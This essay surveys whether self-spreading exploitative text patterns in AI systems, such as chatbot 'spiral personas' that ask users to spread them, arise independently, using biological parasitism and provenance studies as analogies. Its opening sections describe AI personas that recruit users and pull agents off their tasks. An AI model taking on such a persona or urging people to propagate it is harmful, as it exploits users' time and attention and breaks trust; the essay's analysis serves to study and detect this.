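# Whether self-spreading exploitative patterns will arise independently in different AI ecosystems

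## What would count as an independent origin?

A parasite is an organism that lives in or on a host organism and takes what it needs from the host. Parasites have evolved from free-living ancestors in many separate branches of life. Since 2025, some researchers and essayists have also used the word for text containing ideas, characters or instructions that lead an AI system, or the person talking to it, to pass them on to other systems and people, and that leave whoever passes them on worse off in some way.

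Whether such patterns keep arising in places that have had no contact with each other affects whether a company can get rid of them for good. Suppose it finds one, blocks the text and deletes every stored copy. That ends the problem if all known cases descend from a single accident. But if ordinary conditions in these systems keep producing new patterns, the company should expect another. It is hard to tell which is true by comparing the cases, because two patterns can match closely even when neither came from the other, and a garbled copy can look quite different from its source.

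### Replicators and hosts

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in 1976 as a more general term than "gene". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his later definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made". That definition includes even a shopping list that someone photocopies, so from here on "replicator" means only what Dawkins called an active replicator, one whose own features affect how often it is copied. A chain letter is active because its words persuade people to send it on.

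A replicator persists as information. A gene loses half its material each time it replicates, and only its sequence lasts. The philosophers Sterelny, Smith and Dickison add that there must be copies of copies. A mint stamps out millions of coins, but none of them is the pattern for the next one. Likewise, a sentence that a language model produces a million times is not a replicator unless some of that output gets back into something that produces more of it.

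A host is the person, model, agent or organism whose resources a replicator uses to copy itself. A parasite is a replicator that leaves its host worse off, while a mutualist leaves its host better off. An exploitative pattern is a parasite made of information. It might take up a person's time and attention, use computing power, or keep an agent from doing its assigned task.

In 2025 users began to report "spiral personas", chatbot characters that were prone to mystical talk and asked people to spread them. Douglas's essay *Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is the underlying pattern of information, which can live in models and in people, and that the persona is closer to a symptom. The essay treats the model as a host, like a person who spends all day posting on a persona's behalf. A persona may therefore sincerely ask for peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that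 spreads aggressively and harms the people who carry it. Whether a pattern is a mutualist depends on what happens to its hosts rather than on how kind the persona seems.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line for AI agents. It defines a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents adopting it to transmit it, and compares any other change in an agent's behaviour to the symptoms of a disease. Two personas with different names and manners may therefore count as one origin, if they are symptoms of the same pattern, and personas that share a name may be unrelated.

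If patterns are copied loosely enough, independent origins cannot be counted, because nobody can say where one pattern stops and a new one starts. Critics raised this problem when Dawkins proposed "memes" as replicators in human culture, arguing that ideas have no clear boundaries and change too much in the retelling to count as copies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars of culture have largely abandoned the memetic approach. Inexact copying does not rule out selection among ideas, however. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out that natural selection needs only variation, differences in reproductive success that follow from the variation, and some tendency for offspring to resemble parents.

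### Where a pattern can live

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time. It gets its habits from training data, which consists of a huge number of web pages, books and other documents, followed by a much smaller set of example answers and preference data (comparisons marking one answer as better than another). After training, the developer normally doesn't change the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the next version.

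When it runs, a model uses its weights and its context, which consists of the instructions, conversation and documents it has been given. The context disappears when the session ends. An agent is a model with tools that let it run programs, edit files or send messages. Many agents also keep memory files, which they read at the start of later sessions. A pattern can therefore last for an hour in a context, for months in a memory file or on a web page, or in the weights for as long as anyone runs the model.

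Many products run on the same few models. A bank's help desk and a homework app may both send their users' words to one model, so if both products show the same odd behavior, they may count as a single host.

These patterns spread as text while the models stay where they are. AI programs that copy whole models, weights included, from one computer to another are a separate subject.

### Copy, common cause or convergence

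When the same pattern appears in two places, there are three possible explanations. One instance may be a copy of the other. Both may have a common cause, such as the same training data. Or they may have converged, reaching the same form separately because similar conditions favour it.

Biologists often face this choice, for example when they study fish that live in icy seawater. These fish make antifreeze proteins, which stick to small ice crystals and stop them growing. There are several types of these proteins, scattered in an odd pattern among fish species. Graham, Hobbs and colleagues (2013) review the types in *Helical Antifreeze Proteins Have Independently Evolved in Fishes on Four Occasions*, and together the types illustrate all three explanations.

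One type occurs only in the group of related fishes that includes the ocean pout. The simplest explanation is that the living species inherited it from a shared ancestor. None of them got it from another living species, so this is the biological version of a common cause.

Another type of antifreeze protein occurs in herring and smelt, whose lineages parted more than 100 million years ago. In *Lateral Transfer of a Lectin-Like Antifreeze Protein Gene in Fishes*, Graham, Lougheed and colleagues (2008) drew two family trees, one from the antifreeze protein and one from a stretch of DNA unrelated to antifreeze. The trees differ greatly. The Japanese smelt's protein matches the herring's at 84% of positions, but matches that of its close relative, the rainbow smelt, at only 79%. The gene's introns, stretches that the cell discards before it builds the protein, are also nearly the same in herring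 and smelt. Mutations should have scrambled them over such a long time if, as other biologists had suggested, a distant ancestor had the gene and nearly all its descendants lost it. The team concluded that the gene had passed sideways between species, so this case counts as copying rather than independent origin.

By contrast, the 2013 paper concludes that the type of antifreeze protein in its title arose by convergence from four different starting points. Four groups of fishes make these spiral proteins, in which more than half the building blocks are alanine. In three of the groups (all but the snailfishes), some of the proteins are so similar that their repeating segments line up, and anyone comparing only the proteins would conclude that they were related. The team also compared the DNA around the protein-coding part and the codon usage, which is the preference for some DNA spellings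 of a protein building block over others that give the same result. Both differed strikingly between the four groups. Among sculpins, which are close relatives, the proteins varied a good deal while the surrounding DNA stayed more than 90% the same.

Similarity in features that don't affect function is better evidence of a shared origin than similarity in features that do. Two antifreeze proteins may have similar ice-binding parts because both must bind ice, so that similarity is weak evidence of a shared origin. But many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so if the DNA sequences also match, the likely reason is shared ancestry or copying.

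Parasites make this caution more pressing. *Evolution of parasitism along convergent lines* explains that unrelated parasites end up looking alike because they must all get into a host, survive there and reach the next one, and few ways of doing so succeed. *A synthesis tree of the Copepoda*, which covers a group of small crustaceans that includes many parasites, therefore grades its evidence for separate origins. The strongest evidence is a parasite's own DNA placing it apart from the other parasites on the family tree. The next grade covers parasites that nobody has sequenced but whose free-living relatives have a place on the tree. The weakest covers cases that rest on anatomy alone. Most claims about AI patterns so far would belong in the weakest grade, because observers have compared how the patterns look.

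### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met the same difficulty in 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent customs in some 350 cultures. He had found that certain customs were associated with more complex societies, and he interpreted this as a sequence through which societies develop. Francis Galton objected that cultures borrow customs from their neighbours and inherit them from common ancestors, so Tylor could not count each culture as separate evidence until he had allowed for both. Researchers still call this Galton's problem.

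Statisticians treat n cases with an average correlation r as carrying about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. Ten chatbots that all show the same odd behaviour would count as about 3.6 independent cases if r is 0.2, and about 1.1 if r is 0.9. But r is hard to estimate, because outsiders seldom know how much training data two companies share.

It is also possible to mistake independent origins for a shared one. In the early twentieth century, Grafton Elliot Smith and William Perry traced all human culture to ancient Egypt, citing pyramids around the world as evidence. But stone piles tend to need a wide base to stay standing, so different builders could arrive at a similar shape without copying each other.

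Galton's problem also applies when two appearances of a pattern share a cause. They are independent in the sense that neither is a copy of an earlier one, but they count as only one piece of evidence about how readily such patterns arise. A developer may be able to remove the shared cause. Convergence, where the appearances have separate causes, is more worrying because there is no single source to remove.

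Researchers can draw part of a family tree of models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of 21 openly available models and correctly identified every related pair. But its definition treats two models as independent if their training began from different random numbers, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's answers. That definition suits a dispute over who owns a model, but it is too loose for this question, because shared data and borrowed answers are the connections at issue.

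Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a marker of ancestry closer to the biologists' useless spelling. Developers shuffle training examples at random, and models retain later examples slightly better than earlier ones. A model descended from another therefore carries a faint trace of the original's training order, which serves no purpose. A separately trained model shows no such trace, even if it was trained on identical data. The method can work on a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) of output, but only for someone who knows the original order and has the resources to repeat the end of the training run. It also traces only the ancestry of models, and an idea can pass between unrelated models.

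Similar output is a much poorer guide to shared ancestry. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that separately trained models with similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. The PhyloLM method infers family trees from models' outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested it on 30 models and found almost no relation between distance on the tree and whether models gave the same wrong answers, with an average correlation of 0.017. An adjusted measure of agreement showed a weak relation. The test used only a chat format, which may have put PhyloLM at a disadvantage.

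### One phrase in two chatbots

Suppose that chatbots from two companies both begin to mention a brass heron, in conversations where nobody has brought up birds.

The first things to check are whether both products run on the same model and how surprising the match is. Different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each answered open-ended questions 50 times, and the 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that most pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people, and not only in English. But *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that any two answers to one prompt look similar by the usual measure. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed the original study's threshold for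 sameness. A fair test needs controls, as *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) argues for the related task of matching a model to its parent. Here, the controls would be chatbots with no suspected link, given the same questions. If they all produce the heron, it is a stock phrase and not evidence of a special connection between the two companies.

If the controls come back clean, when and where the heron appeared can help distinguish copying from a common cause. If it was copied, it should appear in one chatbot first, then on public pages or in shared files, and only then in the other chatbot, whose developer collected its training data after those pages went up. A misspelling or pointless detail that appears in both would be strong evidence of copying, as the introns were in herring and smelt. If there was a common cause, the heron should appear in both chatbots without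 any such route, it should be in a dataset both companies used, and a model trained without that dataset should lack it.

Convergence is a poor explanation for the brass heron, because nothing about being a chatbot makes that image more likely. Convergence becomes plausible when the wording differs but the function is the same, for example if one chatbot asks users to save its messages and the other asks them to post its messages somewhere. The best evidence would be an experiment in which a fresh model, with no access to the text or the suspect data, develops the same behaviour under the same conditions.

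A pattern that appears in several developers' models may come from similar training data rather than independent origins. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI for 20,000 stories. At least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of them. "Elias" was about 900 times as common as in published novels. The Allen Institute publishes its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. The words were rare in the web text and a little less rare in the later, smaller datasets, where 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained at least one. Within those later datasets, the share rose from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data. Hamilton and Mimno think all four developers probably used preference data of this kind.

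That points to a common cause, though not conclusively, since the other three companies' data are closed. It also doesn't explain how a pattern found in a few percent of the training stories came to appear in nearly nine in ten of the outputs. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from adult content and copyrighted characters, and so towards bland characters such as lighthouse keepers. If they are right, the name came from shared data and similar pressures at four companies made it more common, which would be a common cause with some convergence.

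In the second case, the developer could examine its own training process. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI reasoned that an internet fashion would have spread more evenly across the product. The cause was a training reward that favoured answers containing such creatures. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, yet GPT-5.5, which never had it, mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause, and the example answers it was trained on contained many goblins. OpenAI describes a loop in which model-written answers become training material for later models. This loop copied the goblin mentions, and the reward made copies more likely, so this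 harmless habit meets the definition of a replicator.

Something similar may be happening with Elias Thorne. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) reports that people hardly searched for that full name before late 2025, which makes an older web legend an unlikely source. By 2026 the name was appearing in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites. Developers who collect web text from now on will collect pages that mention him. If their next model writes about Elias Thorne, it will be much harder to tell whether the name came from those pages or from wherever the first models got it.

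## How often has parasitism evolved in living things?

*Independent origins of parasitism in Animalia* (Weinstein and Kuris, 2016) reports that parasitism has evolved at least 223 times among animals alone. So many independent origins suggest that parasitism evolves repeatedly under ordinary conditions. But the count is limited evidence for this, because nobody knows how many lineages had the chance to become parasites and didn't.

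### The animal count

Earlier estimates held that parasitism had evolved around 60 times. In Live Science's *Parasite Evolution*, Sara Weinstein explains that nobody had studied the question systematically, and that surveys had focused on parasites that matter to people, such as tapeworms, while overlooking mites and flies. She and her adviser, Armand Kuris, spent five or six years reviewing more than a century of research to find each parasitic group's closest relatives that live without a host. If a family of parasitic snails is surrounded by free-living relatives in the evolutionary tree, its ancestors probably became parasitic after splitting from them, so the family counts as one origin.

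Their strict definition required a parasite to live with its host and also feed on it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Parasites Became So Popular*. This excluded mosquitoes, which feed on people but don't live on them. It also excluded young cuckoos, which live in their host's nest but eat the food their foster parents bring, not the foster parents themselves.

The 223 origins fall in 15 of the 35 phyla, the main divisions of the animal kingdom. Arthropods, the phylum of insects, spiders and crustaceans, account for 143 of them, nematodes (roundworms) for 18 and flatworms for 13 (Berezow 2016, *Parasitism Evolved at Least 223 Times Among Animals*). Weinstein and Kuris found that parasitic worms, which dominate the study of animal parasites, make up only 20% of the independently evolved groups. Parasitism is almost absent from the deuterostomes, the branch that includes starfish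 and all the vertebrates. The one vertebrate case is the pearlfish, an eel-like fish that lives inside sea cucumbers and eats their reproductive organs.

Ten of these origins produced 90% of described parasitic species, and perhaps 40% of all animal species. Yong (2016), in *Animals Have Evolved Into Parasites At Least 200 Times*, reports that all ten groups became parasitic before the time of the dinosaurs. The other 213 or more origins account for the remaining tenth of parasitic species. The number of parasites is therefore a poor measure of how often parasitism evolves, and an AI pattern that turns up in thousands of conversations might likewise have started only once. Weinstein and Kuris found that, on average, parasitic groups diversify about as much as their free-living relatives.

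UCSB's *SPONGING OFF OTHERS* (2016) gives the simplest explanation for the many origins of parasitism among arthropods, which is that they have so many species and therefore so many chances to evolve it. Species numbers can't fully explain the pattern, because parasitism has evolved fewer times among beetles, the most diverse arthropods, than among mites or flies. Weinstein told Yong in 2016 that the groups prone to parasitism tend to have flexible, opportunistic diets, and that animals used to short-lived food sources might become parasites more easily. She had not yet tested this idea at the time.

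Weinstein and Kuris think parasitism rarely evolves because a parasite, as they define it, must both live in or on another animal and feed on it. Few of the many animals that live in or on others, or are shaped like worms, meet both requirements. A generalist predator feeds on other animals but doesn't live with them. A filter feeder may spend its life attached to another animal, but it strains its food from the water. Each would have to evolve the habit it lacks to become a parasite.

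Most barnacles are filter feeders, but a few have become parasites so altered that the adult is little more than a network of tubes inside the host and a reproductive body outside it. In *From commensalism to parasitism within a genus-level clade of barnacles*, Watanabe, Uyeno and colleagues (2023) used molecular evidence to trace one shift to parasitism within a small group of close relatives. The group's parasites evolved from commensals, which live on another animal without doing it much harm.

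### Six ways to be a parasite

Poulin (2011), in *The Many Roads to Parasitism*, argues that parasites descended from many different ancestors have converged on six ways of living. He sorts these by how many hosts one generation of the parasite uses, what happens to those hosts, and how the parasite gets from one host to the next.

| Strategy | What the parasite does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitoid | Grows in one host and normally kills it | Braconid wasps in caterpillars |
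| Parasitic castrator | Lets its one host live but stops it reproducing | Rhizocephalan barnacles in crabs |
| Directly transmitted parasite | Uses one host, usually with mild or moderate harm | Lice |
| Trophically transmitted parasite | Reaches its final host when that host eats an earlier one | Tapeworms |
| Vector-transmitted parasite | Travels between hosts in a blood-feeding animal | The malaria parasite |
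| Micropredator | Feeds briefly on several hosts in turn | Leeches |

Each of the six parasitic strategies has evolved more than once. Poulin describes them as peaks in an adaptive landscape, which lineages reach from different starting points because organisms with intermediate strategies fare poorly.

The table by itself is not much evidence for this, because almost any parasite would fit somewhere in a scheme based on whether it uses one host or several and whether it leaves them dead, sterile or neither. Better evidence for Poulin's view is that other features go along with the categories, or with where a parasite lives. Tapeworms and thorny-headed worms are unrelated, but both live in guts full of digested food, and both have lost their mouths and digestive systems. Poulin also compared 21 independent lineages of arthropods that live on the outside of their hosts. Micropredators more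 often laid their eggs off the host, and directly transmitted parasites more often laid them on it. These patterns are only tendencies, since most of the 194 possible pairings of traits he looked at had turned up at least once, though some were much more common than others.

The six strategies also describe where lineages end up more than how they begin. Poulin thinks most parasitic lineages began as directly transmitted parasites, and that some of their descendants later became deadlier or added a second host.

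### Twelve origins in plants, seven in birds

Independent origins of parasitism are easier to count in smaller groups. Nickrent (2020), in *Parasitic angiosperms*, finds that parasitism has evolved 12 times in flowering plants, producing about 4,750 living species. He counts only plants with a haustorium, an organ that grows into another plant and draws out water and nutrients. This excludes plants that get their carbon from another plant through a fungus attached to its roots. Such plants occur in ten families, and including them would raise the total.

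Even with a clear definition, botanists took a long time to agree on how many times parasitism evolved in flowering plants, because parasites that give up photosynthesis tend to lose the leaves and other parts that botanists use to work out which plants are related. *Mitochondrial DNA suggests at least 11 origins of parasitism in angiosperms* (Barkman, McNeal and colleagues, 2007) gave a slightly lower figure than a later review, which gave 12 or 13 because it was unclear whether one family belonged inside a larger parasitic group or beside it.

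Genes can also be misleading evidence of how parasitic plants are related. Studies have placed *Cynomorium*, a root parasite, in several different parts of the family tree, depending on which gene they used. Nickrent attributes some of the disagreement to genes passing between species, as the antifreeze gene did between herring and smelt. He suspects that one study sampled the wrong plant.

As with the animals, a few lineages contain most of the parasitic plant species. About 95% belong to two of the 12 lineages, the broomrape family and the order that includes mistletoes. Dodder and *Cassytha* are a striking case of convergence. Both are parasitic vines and look very much alike, but dodder belongs to the bindweed family and *Cassytha* to the laurels, which are mostly trees and shrubs.

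Birds that are obligate brood parasites lay all their eggs in other birds' nests and never raise their own young. Weinstein and Kuris leave them out, as does Poulin, although he thinks similar arguments about convergence would apply. Brood parasites may be the closest living counterpart of an exploitative pattern made of text, since a cuckoo exploits its host's work without feeding on its body. In *Genomic resources for comparative analyses of obligate avian brood parasitism*, Carroll, Ricemeyer and colleagues (2025) put the number of origins at seven, in four orders of birds. About 100 species, or 1% of all birds, live this way.

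Three of the seven origins are among the cuckoos. The others are in the honeyguides, the cowbirds, a group of African finches and one duck species. Carroll and colleagues also dated the origins by comparing thousands of stretches of DNA from 52 species and calibrating the tree with fossils. The cowbird origin is the most recent, between 1.6 and 4.5 million years ago. The finch origin was 13.7 to 16.8 million years ago, and two of the cuckoo origins could be more than 30 million years old.

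### The missing denominator

Poulin writes that the evolution of parasitism "appears inevitable in any ecosystem", based partly on an experiment with self-copying computer programs. Kuris told Smithsonian Magazine that parasitism is "clearly very difficult to evolve", though both claims can be true.

Suppose that *N* lineages have a chance of becoming parasites, and that each does so with probability *p*. The expected number of origins is then *N* × *p*. Biologists can estimate that product, but a count of origins doesn't give them *N* or *p* separately. If only 1,000 animal lineages ever had a realistic chance, 223 origins would mean that more than a fifth of them took it. If a million did, only about one in 4,500 took it. Even at those long odds, a community of 20,000 lineages would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one parasite. A community of 100 would have about a 2% chance.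 (This treats the lineages as independent, which close relatives are not.)

So parasitism may be "inevitable" in a large ecosystem even if it is "difficult" for any one lineage to evolve. Measuring that difficulty would require counting the lineages that could have become parasitic but didn't. Weinstein compared the 223 origins with the more than 7 million animal species alive today and called parasitism "a fairly rare transition". That is about one origin per 31,000 species, but species are the wrong unit to count. Millions of them inherited parasitism from an ancestor and could not originate it again, while an unknown number of extinct species that could have evolved it left no trace.

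Counts of AI patterns will have the same problem. People report chatbots that recruit their users, but hardly anyone writes up the ones that never did. Twenty reports would suggest that such patterns arise often if there were thirty comparable AI ecosystems, but rarely if there were thirty thousand.

The number of origins is also uncertain, and more likely too low than too high. Mites, flies, copepods and some flatworms are so poorly studied that they probably include origins not yet counted. *A synthesis tree of the Copepoda* lists seven transitions to parasitism on its strongest grade of evidence and others on weaker grades, so the total depends on how much evidence one requires. New family trees also keep changing the estimates. *Evolution of Animal Parasitism in Nematodes of the Suborder Spirurina* (Nagae and Hasegawa, 2026) covers a group of roundworms that are all parasites of animals,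 which would normally suggest one origin, but its reconstruction points to two, one in a branch tied to aquatic invertebrates and the other in a branch tied to millipedes.

Parasitic lineages can also become free-living again. If a free-living group sits between two parasitic groups on the evolutionary tree, parasitism may have evolved twice, or it may have evolved once and then been lost in the free-living group. Weinstein and Kuris found that returns to free life are even rarer than origins of parasitism, which favours two separate origins. But Poulin lists proposed or documented returns in mites, leeches, lampreys and others, and *Expanded gene and taxon sampling of diplomonads shows multiple switches* (Wiśniewska, Salomaki and colleagues, 2024) reports changes in both directions among diplomonads, a group of single-celled organisms.

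The count also depends on what researchers call a parasite. Poulin includes leeches and vampire bats, while Weinstein and Kuris exclude vampire bats because they don't live on their hosts. In 2011 Poulin estimated that obligate parasitism on animals had evolved at least 100 times, counting single-celled parasites and fungi as well as animals. His estimate is less than half of Weinstein and Kuris's count even though it covers a broader range of organisms, which suggests that how hard people look matters at least as much as the definition. The requirement that a parasite harm its host is also hard to apply. *Definitions of parasitism and parasites* finds that biologists often contradict one another about what counts as damage, and it doesn't endorse any one definition.

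The last difficulty is converting between timescales. Animals have existed for more than half a billion years, so 223 origins of parasitism average one every two or three million years across the whole animal kingdom. Nobody can turn that into a rate for AI systems without knowing what corresponds to a generation and how many copies of a text are equivalent to a million years of animal evolution.

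### What comes before an origin

If we can't estimate the overall odds of parasitism evolving, we can still study how new parasites lived before they became parasitic. It is too late to do this for the oldest groups, so Weinstein prefers mites and flies, some of which became parasites recently or are still becoming parasitic. Some of these are facultative parasites, which exploit a host when conditions suit them and otherwise live independently.

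Plants and birds also include both part-time and full-time parasites. The broomrape family contains one non-parasitic genus, *Lindenbergia*, along with facultative (part-time) and obligate (full-time) parasites, according to *Induced cell fate transitions at multiple cell layers configure haustorium development*. One facultative member, *Triphysaria*, can grow to maturity alone but will parasitize any neighbouring plants. Many bird species raise their own chicks and also lay eggs in other nests. Most researchers reasonably see part-time parasitism as a halfway stage, but the part-time parasites alive today are not the ancestors of today's full-time ones, and some will probably always remain part-time.

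Parasitic lineages also repeatedly reuse existing genes. *Striga* and its relatives seem to have evolved the haustorium largely from genes that non-parasitic plants use in their roots and flowers, according to *Transcriptional Basis for Haustorium Formation and Host Establishment in Hemiparasitic Psittacanthus schiedeanus*. This helps explain how a plant could become a parasite without evolving much that was new. It doesn't explain why only 12 lineages did, or help predict which will be next, since practically every flowering plant has roots and flowers.

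Researchers have made more progress with birds, because they can identify some that could have become full-time parasites but didn't. Ducklings feed themselves soon after hatching, whereas young songbirds need their parents to bring them food for weeks. A songbird that stops caring for its young therefore frees up far more effort for laying eggs. If that saved effort drives part-time parasites to become full-time ones, birds with self-feeding chicks should seldom make the change. Dearborn, MacDade and colleagues (2009) note in *Offspring development mode and the evolution of brood parasitism* that brood parasites with self-feeding chicks are almost all part-time, as this explanation predicts.

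These lineages had the supposed halfway stage and stayed in it, so they provide a rough denominator for estimating how often that stage leads to parasitism. Having chicks that take a lot of effort to raise looks like a real condition for most of the seven origins, but the evidence is still thin because there are so few origins and three of them are in one family.

Why birds first laid in other birds' nests is less certain. One old idea is that a female whose nest is destroyed while she is laying lays her next egg in another's. *Nest destruction elicits indiscriminate con- versus heterospecific brood parasitism* describes experiments in which captive female zebra finches that had lost their nests preferred the active nests of other zebra finches to empty ones. An ordinary songbird can therefore behave this way, but the experiments don't show that any of the seven lineages began like this.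 Researchers still disagree about whether parasites of other species started out by parasitizing their own.

The exception to the rule about chicks is the black-headed duck of South America, whose ducklings look after themselves as soon as they leave the host's nest. Lyon, Carminati and colleagues (2022), in *Did extreme nest predation favor the evolution of obligate brood parasitism*, suspected that the duck uses its hosts to protect its eggs. It lays mainly in the nests of two species of coot and one gull, all of which attack predators. The team put painted chicken eggs in 60 artificial nests on the Argentine marshes where the duck breeds. All 40 unguarded nests in coot habitat lost at least one egg within about six days, while a duck egg needs some 23 days to hatch. The 20 nests inside a gull colony lost almost no eggs, and similar eggs placed in the hosts' own nests also survived very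 well.

So the protection is real, and Lyon and colleagues think such heavy predation may be why the black-headed duck is the only bird with self-feeding chicks to have become a full-time parasite. They can't check this with a single case. They would also need to know how well the duck would do if it hid its own nest in thicker reeds and sat on the eggs, which they can't measure because black-headed ducks never nest.

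## Must a population of self-copying things acquire parasites?

Counts of past origins can't settle how readily parasites evolve, so some biologists have instead modeled the simplest population of things that copy themselves and calculated whether it can stay free of parasites. Several have concluded that it can't, but their models support a narrower claim, because the result depends on how the population mixes and how much keeping parasites out burdens hosts.

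### How a parasite takes over

A soup of molecules like RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, could contain both hosts and parasites. Hosts can copy any molecule that carries a certain recognition tag. Parasites carry the tag but can't copy anything, so they multiply only when hosts copy them.

Let H be the density of hosts and P the density of parasites. A molecule has to meet a host before it can multiply, and it meets hosts more often when they are common. Each host therefore gives rise to new hosts at a rate of r_H × H, and each parasite to new parasites at r_P × H, where r_H and r_P measure how quickly a host copies each kind. If both kinds break down equally fast, breakdown does not affect the ratio P/H, which grows at the rate (r_P − r_H)H.

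The parasite will often have the higher copying rate, because it doesn't need the instructions for making copying machinery, and a shorter molecule takes less time to copy. Suppose r_H = 1, r_P = 1.2 and H stays near 1. The ratio of parasites to hosts then grows exponentially at a rate of 0.2, so it rises tenfold every ln(10)/0.2, or about 11.5, time units. One parasite per thousand hosts becomes one per hundred after about 11.5 units and one per ten after about 23. A shortage of building blocks slows both kinds of copying by the same factor, so it delays the takeover without preventing it.

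But parasites need hosts to copy them, and they make hosts scarcer by using up building blocks. Each parasite then meets a host less often, until parasites break down faster than hosts can copy them. By then the hosts may be too scarce to recover, because they also have to meet each other to multiply. They produce new hosts in proportion to H² but break down in proportion to H, so below some density they break down faster than they multiply.

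*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson, 2017) gives a version of this model with limited resources. If resources run out at a density of 1 and hosts break down at a rate of 0.1, the equations imply that hosts alone settle at a density of about 0.89. Any population that falls below about 0.11 dies out, even if no parasites remain.

*Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* (Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues, 2018) analyses the same equations and finds no stable outcome in which hosts and parasites both survive. A parasite that copies too slowly disappears, and one that copies fast enough to invade makes the whole system collapse. Making the parasite harm its hosts directly didn't change this. The two could coexist only when the parasite's growth depended on the number of hosts rather than on the resources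 left in the environment, although it still used up resources the hosts needed. Even then, the parasite's advantage had to roughly balance the hosts' defences.

Unlike all of these parasites, text that spreads between language models doesn't use up the materials that models are made from, and companies go on building models regardless of what text the models pass around. So there is little reason to expect an exploitative pattern to die out by destroying the models that copy it.

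### Space and compartments

The calculation above assumes that every molecule is equally likely to meet every other. On a surface, molecules mostly meet their neighbours, and that changes the result.

Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009), in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, simulated host and parasite molecules on a grid. When the population was well mixed, the parasites evolved to be more and more harmful until everything died. On the grid, the molecules formed travelling waves, with hosts at the front and parasites catching up. A new wave began when a few hosts escaped from the front of an old one. More harmful parasites outcompeted milder ones within a wave, but they let fewer hosts escape, so their waves left fewer successors. Parasites still didn't become harmless, because very mild ones left little empty ground between waves, which allowed stronger parasites to spread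 and replace them.

Strong parasites may even benefit their hosts in such a setting. In *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) found conditions in which such parasites indirectly led hosts to evolve faster copying.

Separating molecules into compartments also helps. In 1987 Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter proposed the stochastic corrector model, in which molecules multiply inside small compartments, perhaps simple cells. *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* describes the steps. Molecules compete inside a compartment, and the selfish ones become more common. When the compartment is full, it splits and its molecules are divided at random, so some of the new compartments get a better mix than their parent had. Those grow and divide sooner, because the useful molecules contribute to something the whole compartment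 needs, such as its metabolism.

The random division of molecules among compartments matters as much as the compartments themselves. Suppose half of all molecules are parasites and a new compartment starts with four molecules drawn at random. One compartment in 16 will have no parasites. If it starts with forty molecules, the chance is about one in a trillion, and selection has practically no parasite-free compartments to favour. *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* likewise attributes the survival of useful molecules to random division combined with selection between compartments.

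Takeuchi and Hogeweg saw this when they added compartments to their simulation. Parasites grew harsher inside almost every compartment, but all the compartments that survived to the end descended from ones with mild parasites.

Hosts and parasites can survive together without selection between compartments. In *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles*, the simulation removed and mixed compartments at random. Both still survived, provided there were many compartments, vigorous mixing and only a modest supply of nutrients.

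Other compartments get rid of parasites. *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* describes simulated cells in which a quarter of the molecules began as parasites that copied 50% faster than useful genes. The parasites were declining by the second generation of cells and had nearly vanished after about 16 generations. None of the simulated conditions produced lasting coexistence between parasites and useful genes. A population of self-copying things therefore doesn't have to keep its parasites, even if copying errors occasionally produce a new one.

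Compartments may also turn a parasite into a partner. In *The first major transition*, Koonin (2026) suggests that the first genes were selfish molecules living inside simple cells that had previously existed without genes. For cells with genes to outcompete those without, gene copying had to become tied to cell division, which partly suppressed selection for the fastest-copying genes.

### The case for inevitability

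Koonin and colleagues knew that space and compartments could stabilise a population, but they argue that a population can't remain free of parasites. They begin by trying to design one that is immune.

A host carries instructions for the copying machinery and a tag that the machinery recognises. If the tag is only a small part of the molecule, an accidental deletion can produce a parasite by removing some of the instructions and leaving the tag intact. To rule this out, the machinery would have to check the entire molecule, so that losing any part of the instructions also stopped the copying.

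Such thorough checking takes energy, and it brings no benefit once it has left the population free of parasites. On this argument, a mutant that checks less thoroughly will sooner or later appear, copy itself using less energy and displace the other hosts. Its descendants are then vulnerable to parasites.

The same reasoning applies to defences that hosts evolve later. If a defence cuts the parasite's copying rate from 1.2 to 0.6, hosts can keep the parasite out as long as their own rate stays above 0.6. Berezovskaya and colleagues confirm that this parasite-free state can be stable, provided the hosts keep the defence and can sustain themselves while it slows their copying. The state is unstable in the long run under the assumption that hosts lose the defence once there are no parasites to resist.

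Some evidence supports that assumption. Koonin and colleagues cite genome comparisons in which microbes lose defence genes significantly more often than other genes, and in which defence genes lower fitness on average. They note that other ways of handling information, such as reading genes, also reduce hosts' fitness, but hosts keep them because losing them would be disastrous. By the same logic, hosts should keep a defence they also need for some other purpose, and the argument for instability would not apply to it.

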